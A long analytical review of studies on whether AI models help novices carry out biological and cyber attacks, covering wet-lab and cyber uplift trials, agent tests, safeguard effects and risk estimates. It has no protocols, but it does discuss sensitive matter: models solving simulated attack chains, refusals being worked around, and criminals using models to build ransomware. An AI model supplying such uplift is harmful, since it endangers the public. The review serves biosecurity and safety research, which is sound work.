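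The usual reply is the modest version of premise 1, that a model helps people use existing knowledge they could not use alone. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) describes this as the main way language models could increase risk. A novice facing thousands of papers has to find the relevant ones, choose between conflicting methods, understand the technical language and notice mistakes. A good tutor helps with all of this using only published material.

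The question-answering study tested this reply by comparing novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet. If public availability were enough, the two groups would have done about as well as each other, but the internet-only group did much worse. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer every half hour. On most task sets, the scores of people with models rose as they worked, while the scores of people with only the internet hardly changed. The internet-only group had hours to find the information, most of which was presumably online, but they could not turn it into correct answers.

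It is less clear which kind of help mattered most. The lack of uplift on the long virology task, where both groups already had the key paper, suggests that models mainly help people find the right source. Participants most often said that explaining concepts was the most useful help (35%), followed by finding information (25%), and only 12% chose detecting errors. Yet an analysis of their written responses found that the correction of major errors was 37 percentage points more common with models. Zhang and colleagues think that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explaining concepts does. The 37-point estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 6 to 67 points, and it relies on language models to classify what participants wrote.

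If error correction is the main benefit, the objection is much weaker. A chatbot can respond to a reader's own attempt and point out misunderstandings, which a published protocol can't do. The UK AI Security Institute adds that models can write a detailed protocol for a particular reader's level of knowledge in seconds, while an expert would need several hours. Few novices could persuade an expert to spend that time on them, especially for a suspicious project.

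Public availability still limits uplift. The more clearly a website or textbook explains something, the less a model can add and the less blocking its answer achieves. In Amazon's biology study, plans written with a search engine were not shown to be much worse than plans written with a model. The objection is therefore strongest for simple facts and well-explained methods, and weakest when someone needs an answer to their own specific problem.

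None of these studies supports Anthropic's more ambitious claim that Fable 5 could provide capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Researchers can grade an answer only if they already know the correct one, and most of the answers they know come from existing science. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) is a rare exception. It tested 12 trained biologists on a danger that was not yet public, and the ten with a chatbot did no better than the two with only the web.

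## Does that knowledge turn into laboratory skill?

Someone with a good protocol still has to carry it out, and many scientists have expected novices to fail at that step. Premise 2 holds that models help novices do more in physical work as well as on a screen. Few researchers have tested this with real cells and equipment, and only Hong and colleagues have done so in a large trial.

### Why practical know-how seemed protective

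The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A baker can judge by touch when dough is ready but would struggle to write down how. Science depends on this kind of knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from written sources alone, and the ones that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one.

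Other scholars applied the idea to weapons. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the know-how for designing nuclear weapons could die out if designers stopped practising and teaching it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the Soviet and American biological programmes with smaller efforts, including those of Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argued that money, materials and published science were not enough, because the work relied on skills that teams built up over years and could not easily pass on to other sites, and because secrecy and poor management made it harder for scientists to learn from one another. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks apparently killed nobody, while its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

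These histories are good evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, but weaker evidence about which obstacle mattered most, because the programmes faced several at once. States also wanted to make weapons in quantity, which is harder than making a small amount. And nobody in these programmes could ask a language model what had gone wrong. If Collins's laser builders needed contact with someone who knew the answers, a chatbot might provide some of the same help.

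How much tacit knowledge a model could provide depends on the kind. Jia and colleagues describe three kinds from earlier research. *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but often haven't. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill. *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of the work. A model trained on enough text can plausibly supply much of the weak kind. It can describe a hand movement, but the novice still has to practise it.

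### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, for the research non-profit Active Site. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

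Staff taught the participants how to work safely and otherwise left them alone. Each task came with a goal but no protocol or definitions. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Together, the five tasks imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA and produce virus particles. The last was to measure an amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The researchers chose harmless stand-ins, including a virus that doesn't cause disease, and designed the tasks so that the products of one could not be used to make something dangerous in the next. Scientists who did not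 know which group a sample came from judged whether it met a standard set in advance.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing harmless virus particles (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

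Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Five people in the internet-only group completed all three, compared with four in the language-model group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the model group's success rate was more than 13 percentage points higher. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. When the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, and the P value fell to 0.025.

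That result is some evidence for premise 2, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers tested only whether models improved performance, and a test that also allowed for worse performance would roughly double the P value. They also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck. Excluding people who stopped attending also weakens the random assignment, although 64 people remained in each group.

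### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main comparison depends on only nine people who succeeded. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate, that interval is consistent with models lowering the rate to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

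The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. With the success rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to models raising success from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a rise to about 17% roughly one time in four.

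Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. It gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though the model group did worse in the raw result. The two results differ because the analysis uses the other tasks, where people with models mostly did better, to adjust an estimate based on very few successes. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio was about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that models helped at all.

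The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who keeps going with a task is counted at several steps in a row. An analysis that accounted for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

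An attacker needs the finished product, so partial progress is of no direct use. But someone who has reached the later steps after eight weeks may be closer to finishing in week twelve than someone who never started, which the trial was too short to test.

Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none and a very large one unlikely, at least for these models and novices. An effect of 1.4 times is well below the 4.16-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues report for computer-based tasks, even allowing for their figure being an odds ratio. Hong and colleagues think much of the advantage models give on paper disappears in the laboratory. The gap between the two studies supports this view, though the tasks and participants were different.

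### The result surprised the experts

Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
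| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well untrained people would do without help. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how much they once had to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other forecasters could be partly chance.

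Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of the 65 did not change their estimates. That is a reasonable response to a trial that measured only one of the conditions for an attack and could not measure it precisely.

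METR (2026) considers the internet-only result valuable in itself because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Researchers can compare the results of later trials with this measured baseline.

### Videos, practice and heavier use

People who had access to models sent them an average of 23 messages a day and used them more than any single website. Yet both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any individual model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some skills better than text does, such as handling cells without contaminating them or seeing whether they are healthy.

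The popularity of YouTube suggests that a chatbot is a poor teacher of physical technique, but also that novices can pick up some of this tacit knowledge from free videos, without a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells to the required standard, a task that Hong and colleagues say people traditionally learn from a mentor. If so many people can do it with a search engine, lack of hands-on training was a weaker barrier than the older literature implied, even before language models existed.

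As the weeks passed, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped, while people with models became less convinced that they were helping. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. The users' doubts were partly justified, because models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

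Within the model group, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, whether use was measured by the amount of text exchanged or the number of photographs uploaded. The odds ratio for heavier text use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

The UK AI Security Institute reports the opposite. It says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute does not report the number of participants, the success rate or any result for a comparison group.

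The two findings may not conflict. Asking a model questions may have helped more with the institute's tasks than with growing cells, and the institute's participants may have used models better. Both comparisons are also hard to interpret because researchers randomly assigned access to a model, but participants decided how much to use it. Motivated people may use a model more and also practise more, which would make heavy use look beneficial. People who are stuck may also use it more, which would make heavy use look useless. Only a trial that assigned different amounts of use, or different training in how to use models, could separate these explanations.

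The UK government went further than the institute, saying that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". That may be true, but the institute's published statement reported only that novices succeeded with a model, not that they would have failed without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of novices succeeded at growing cells without a model, so success alone is weak evidence of uplift.

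### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Staff recruited ten colleagues who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein.

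On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly everyone completed the first day, so most of the difference arose on the second. The difference is too small to be strong evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, chance alone would put its users ahead by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

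After a second attempt, four of the five ChatGPT users had finished. The internet-only total is unclear, because the text reports one additional success, which would make two, but then gives the total as three. Biologists also helped participants who were stuck to continue or plan a second attempt. A novice attacker working alone would not have this help, so even the first-attempt figures may be higher than such a person would achieve.

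The pilot is more useful for what the staff saw people do. In early sessions, participants tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, but they found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The later version avoided that mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A test of the model's biological knowledge would miss these failures of communication between a model and a beginner.

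The Los Alamos researchers conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on such details and give up on statistical significance, because people vary too much and trials are too hard to run. Close observation can explain why somebody succeeds or fails, but a government that wants to know how many more people would succeed needs studies with larger groups.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

By the original count in Hong and colleagues' trial, 56 of the 77 people with access to language models requested the correct materials for the DNA task, but only 12 produced the correct DNA. The other 44 seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it, as the tacit knowledge argument predicts.

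In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and chat records. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Participants choose the pieces by comparing sequences on a computer, which requires no manual skill and is the sort of work where a model should be most useful.

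The researchers therefore recounted, using what each person did in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models | Lost before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 17 |

On this count, 31 people began lab work with a design that could not have worked, while 17 had a workable design and still failed. The success rate at the hands-on stage could then be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

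This changes the interpretation of the trial a good deal, because better models can correct a bad design much more easily than poor manual technique. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

That calculation favors the models. The 29 people who found a workable design were probably more careful or more able than the 31 who didn't, so those 31 might have succeeded less often even with the right design. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of them would have made some other mistake in the laboratory. Even with a workable design, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill remains a serious obstacle.

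The recount covers only the people who had models. Without the same recount for the internet-only group, it can't show whether models made design errors more or less common. It therefore explains failures within one group but does not give a new estimate of uplift. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. More than 80% of each group failed to produce virus particles, a separate task that someone with perfect advice about DNA would still have had to complete.

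It is also unclear how many of the 31 unworkable designs were caused by the models rather than the novices. A model can give a good answer that a novice misunderstands, or a bad one because the novice left out something important. So the finding that newer models handle badly written questions better is as relevant as the finding that they make fewer mistakes.

### SecureBio's case against relying on inexperience

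Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they object to treating every laboratory skill as if it were that hard to learn. They estimate how long a beginner needs for each one:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
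| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that an outsider could learn the skills at the top of the table because training materials are easy to find, people become competent within weeks, and many procedures still work when the person makes some mistakes. They also point to the number of people who have learned. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living organisms, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

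These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of the students had teachers and working equipment. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial are closer to the case that worries SecureBio. About four in five passed the liquid-measuring test and more than half could grow cells, which supports Jia and colleagues, but fewer than one in five managed each of the harder tasks.

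That does not refute their timetable, because Jia and colleagues allow weeks to months for learning to follow a whole procedure, and the trial gave each person 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. But it is a reason to be cautious about estimates based on professional experience. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, and the virologists who expected 30% of unaided novices to complete the core sequence were also experienced.

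The main disagreement is about how much expert judgement an attacker would need. If the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, as Jia and colleagues believe, the years it takes to become an expert are irrelevant. A sceptic can reply that long projects seldom go to plan, so a novice will eventually meet a problem that no manual covers and have to decide what to try next. Because a detailed demonstration of how little skill an attack requires would help attackers, neither side can settle the matter in public, and outsiders have to take part of SecureBio's claim on trust.

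Expert judgement may matter in the laboratory, and the evidence suggests that models can often supply it on individual problems. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on photographs and questions that a struggling beginner might send, such as those about contamination or a puzzling instrument reading. In mid-2025, models outperformed experts on this test for the first time. Such help could replace some of the advice a student gets from a supervisor, if the beginner notices the problem and asks the model about it.

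Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents were given the evidence available at the time and asked for the next step. It graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

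A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. An expert using a model can supply that hint but a novice usually can't, which suggests that current models may help people who already have some training more than novices. The test is limited as evidence about misuse because the decisions came from original research, which calls for more judgement than repeating a known procedure, and because a laboratory's actual choice isn't always the only good one.

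Trained scientists report something similar. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. One reason may be that laboratory evidence is messy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that laboratory workers deal with failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations, while older benchmarks often use tidy figures selected for publication.

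On balance, inexperience still keeps most novices from succeeding within a couple of months, with or without a model. It is much less certain to stop a patient novice, who could keep practising and would have better advice than the participants had in 2025. SecureBio is right that governments should not treat inexperience as a safeguard, but its argument does not show that many novices would succeed.

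### No comparable trial of 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. Developers do test new models on laboratory work, but not always with people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra, working alone in a simulation, had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. Such a test can show whether a model can plan an experiment, but not whether a novice could understand the plan or whether anyone could make it work with real cells.

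The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed did not expect a dramatic change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core sequence in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues traced so many failures to designs that could not have worked. They may also have been overcautious, because they had just seen their earlier forecasts turn out far too high.

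Repeating the study with current models would show whether better advice produces more finished experiments, but a precise answer would require more participants or more time for each of them. With the same number of participants and a similar success rate in the internet-only group, researchers would probably detect a gain of 15 percentage points but would miss a doubling of the success rate more often than not.

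## Cyberattacks, where the model can do part of the work

Computer security is a useful check on the laboratory results because hacking requires no manual skill and happens entirely on a screen, where models are strongest. A model running as an agent can also do some of the work itself by issuing commands. If a lack of manual skill were all that held back the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, chatbots should help novices far more with hacking. In the first large trial, chatbots gave little measurable help with finishing an attack, though within months an agent had completed the same tasks almost unaided.

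### A trial with simulated attacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI tools and compared them with the other half, who had none. The study was about attackers below expert level, so participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. They worked on three *attack chains*, each a series of steps leading to a complete simulated attack. The tools were chatbots based on leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

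Most of the estimated gains in finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and AI raised their success rate from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. The harder chains provide even less evidence about uplift because, as in the laboratory trial, hardly anyone finished.

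Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, their times would make the AI group look slower.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient, so the results reflect the products as sold rather than the models' full ability.

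### Help with starting and help with finishing

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue. "Execution" uplift, by contrast, would help people at every stage.

The difference affects whether anyone completes an attack. In the earlier example of a five-step project, someone with an even chance of success at each step had about a 3% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance of success to 90% at the first step alone, the chance of finishing rises to only about 6%, compared with 59% if it does so at all five steps.

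Onboarding could still increase the number of attackers over time, because someone who gets past the first step may keep practising instead of giving up. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and AI developers to avoid enabling new attackers. But the trial was too short to show whether early encouragement leads to later skill.

### Do the least skilled gain most?

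Researchers call it *skill-levelling* when AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain among novices may be an example, but they describe the evidence as limited. The pattern comes from one easy chain, and technical participants may have gained less because more of them could finish it without help, which left less room to improve.

Results from a much larger competition suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand reported on 1,078 teams in a contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, where AI use was associated with large gains for elite teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. The contest did not assign AI to teams at random, so the elite teams may have differed in other ways, and a training company has an interest in showing that skill still matters.

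Both results could be right. A chatbot can teach beginners the basics, which experts already know, while experts are better at directing an AI through a difficult problem and noticing its mistakes. If so, the experts' advantage should shrink as models need less direction.

### Handing over the whole task

RAND then gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved all of them, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person in charge did little except deal with frozen processes.

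| | Trial with people | Test of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Participants, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent finished all of them |

The agent cost less than $20 in total. RAND published the trial in late May 2026, and by then its finding that novices could not complete the harder attacks was already out of date.

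Researchers ran the agent themselves in a demonstration with no comparison group. In at least one case, a model built on progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. But the operators did so little that it is hard to see where a novice would have failed, apart from installing the software. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find the installation daunting, but add that chatbots can help with it.

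Once a user can delegate a task like this, "novice uplift" says less about the novice. For a task that novices can't do alone, uplift is roughly the product of three shares:

uplift ≈ (users who get the agent running) × (users whom the safeguards don't stop) × (attempts in which the model succeeds)

If the shares are 80%, 50% and 90%, about 36% of novices succeed. Better safeguards that let through only 10% of users, instead of 50%, would cut this to about 7%. The result depends very little on what the user knows about computer security. The formula is a simplification, since persistent users try more than once and someone still has to choose a target and recognise a failure. But it explains why benchmark scores, which can be poor predictors of how well people use a chatbot's advice, predict uplift better when the model does the work.

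The model's share has risen quickly. AISI rates security tasks by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 as the trial began. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so the test was too easy to measure its limit.

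AISI also runs longer simulations, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. These results supersede the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding, reported by TechInformed, that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

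AISI also found that giving a model more computing time improved its results, with no sign of levelling off, and that the operator needed no technical sophistication to do this. A novice can therefore pay for some of the performance that once required skill.

All these tests leave out active defenders, who are an important part of a real attack. In AISI's simulated networks, the attacker also started with access already gained. RAND's challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, which are puzzles designed to be solvable. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. That is plausible for neglected systems, but the tests don't show that a novice's agent could get past a competent security team. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, and a test of attack alone can't measure that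 effect.

### How long safeguards can hold novices back

If the model can do the work, a novice's success depends heavily on the developer's safeguards, which work only while the novice has to use that developer's model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Refusals did little to impede AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

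The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, and performed about as well on short security tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. Nobody appears to have published a test of GLM-5.2 on RAND's challenges, and it may not be able to finish them. But the comparison suggests that safeguards on closed models delay novices by months, which is useful mainly if defenders fix their systems in the meantime.

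### Low-skilled criminals in developers' records

AI companies can see some of what criminals ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a person with only basic coding skills who used Claude to develop *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The person sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the person could not have built or repaired the ransomware's central parts without Claude.

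This is close to what premise 2 predicts, because the result was a working product that the seller put on the market. But it is one case without a comparison, and the company inferred the seller's ability from how the person used Claude. The marginal risk is also smaller than it first appears, because unskilled criminals could already use malicious code written by better programmers. The buyers therefore gained little, but someone with few skills could now become a supplier.

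In a more recent case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the activist used AI agents throughout the campaign and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The case clearly shows that AI can replace a team, but it is weaker evidence that AI can replace skill, because the activist also built specialised tools with the model's help, which may have required programming experience.

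Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader group of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic also reports that the least-skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

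These figures fit the idea that models make an attacker's own skill less important, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without Claude. Claude graded each user's skill from the prompts and tools, and errors in those grades would weaken any correlation. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

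Most of these users were still preparing attacks. About two-thirds got help developing malicious software, while only 6.5% used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

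Developers have found little sign of AI inventing new kinds of attack. OpenAI said it had no evidence of its models giving attackers novel capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). In its 2026 report, Anthropic likewise says that none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique. It adds that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. So far, AI has mainly changed how much one person can do with familiar methods.

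### Agents that run biological software

Delegation also affects computational biology, where scientists use specialised AI tools to predict and design proteins and other biological molecules. Lee, Worland and colleagues note in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that people commonly assume these tools require deep expertise, and that agents may lower this barrier. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) that agents can now do some design work for less experienced users instead of only explaining it.

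In a small case study, one of the three, an AI engineer with no biology background, spent a weekend using an agent to modify a biological model, which had previously required experience in computational biology. Righetti and colleagues judge that the modified model adds little risk because better ones are already public. The engineer knew a good deal about AI and could use code published by other scientists, so the case does not show that a complete beginner could do the same. They say that a more precise claim would need a formal study with a comparison group.

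In the laboratory trial, many novices chose the wrong pieces of DNA on a computer before they began the practical work. An agent could probably have prevented some of these failures, but it could not have grown the cells for the novices. Righetti and colleagues expect that automated laboratories may eventually take over some physical work. Until then, a biology novice can delegate the design but still has to obtain the materials and carry out the experiment, whereas in a cyberattack the agent can also run the commands.

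## Would more capable novices mean more attacks?

Premise 3 is that some people want to do serious harm and lack of ability is the main thing stopping them. This is partly true of ordinary cybercrime, where people with few skills already use models to make money. Attacks meant to kill many people are much rarer. If hardly anyone wants to carry one out, or if something other than lack of skill usually stops those who do, even a large uplift would add few attacks.

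### Attempts times success

For any group of people:

expected successful attacks = number who try × each one's chance of success

The total is the sum over all groups. "Expected" means an average over many imagined repetitions, so 0.1 expected attacks is roughly a one-in-ten chance of one attack.

In an example with invented figures, a language model becomes available to 1,000 novices and 10 experts who are all attempting an attack.

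| Group | Number who try | Success without the model | Success with the model | Expected successes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| Experts | 10 | 5% | 8% | 0.3 |

The model doubles the novices' chance of success and raises the experts' by 60%, but the experts account for three-quarters of the added successes because their chance was much higher to begin with. Novices would account for most of the added successes if 5,000 of them tried instead of 1,000, or if the model raised their chance to 0.05%. An uplift trial measures only the change in success, so it can't show which group adds more danger.

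A model might also change how many people try. Someone who expects a project to take a year and almost certainly fail has little reason to start, but might start if it looked feasible. Trials can't measure this, because researchers recruit the participants and give them the task.

### How many people would try?

In place of invented figures, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used estimates from case studies, interviews and surveys. The report, for the research organisation GovAI, covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. These are the central estimates without advanced AI help:

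| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Of those, could also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

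The practical obstacles include obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Multiplying down each column gives about a 0.8% chance per year that somebody releases a virus, and the PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of that chance. Righetti thinks about one release in five would become an epidemic, which would make the annual chance of an epidemic about 0.15%.

Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make the virus and helps them plan. The estimates also assume that AI helps the other groups somewhat, and that graduates and the general public become twice as likely to try. The number of people able to carry out the attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1%. Multiplying the new figures gives graduates without a biology PhD about 60% of the risk and the PhDs about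 a fifth. On these estimates, experts are the main danger today, but less-trained people would overtake them if models became good enough.

No published trial has found a gain that large in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found none in their core tasks, although they tested 2025 models on different tasks.

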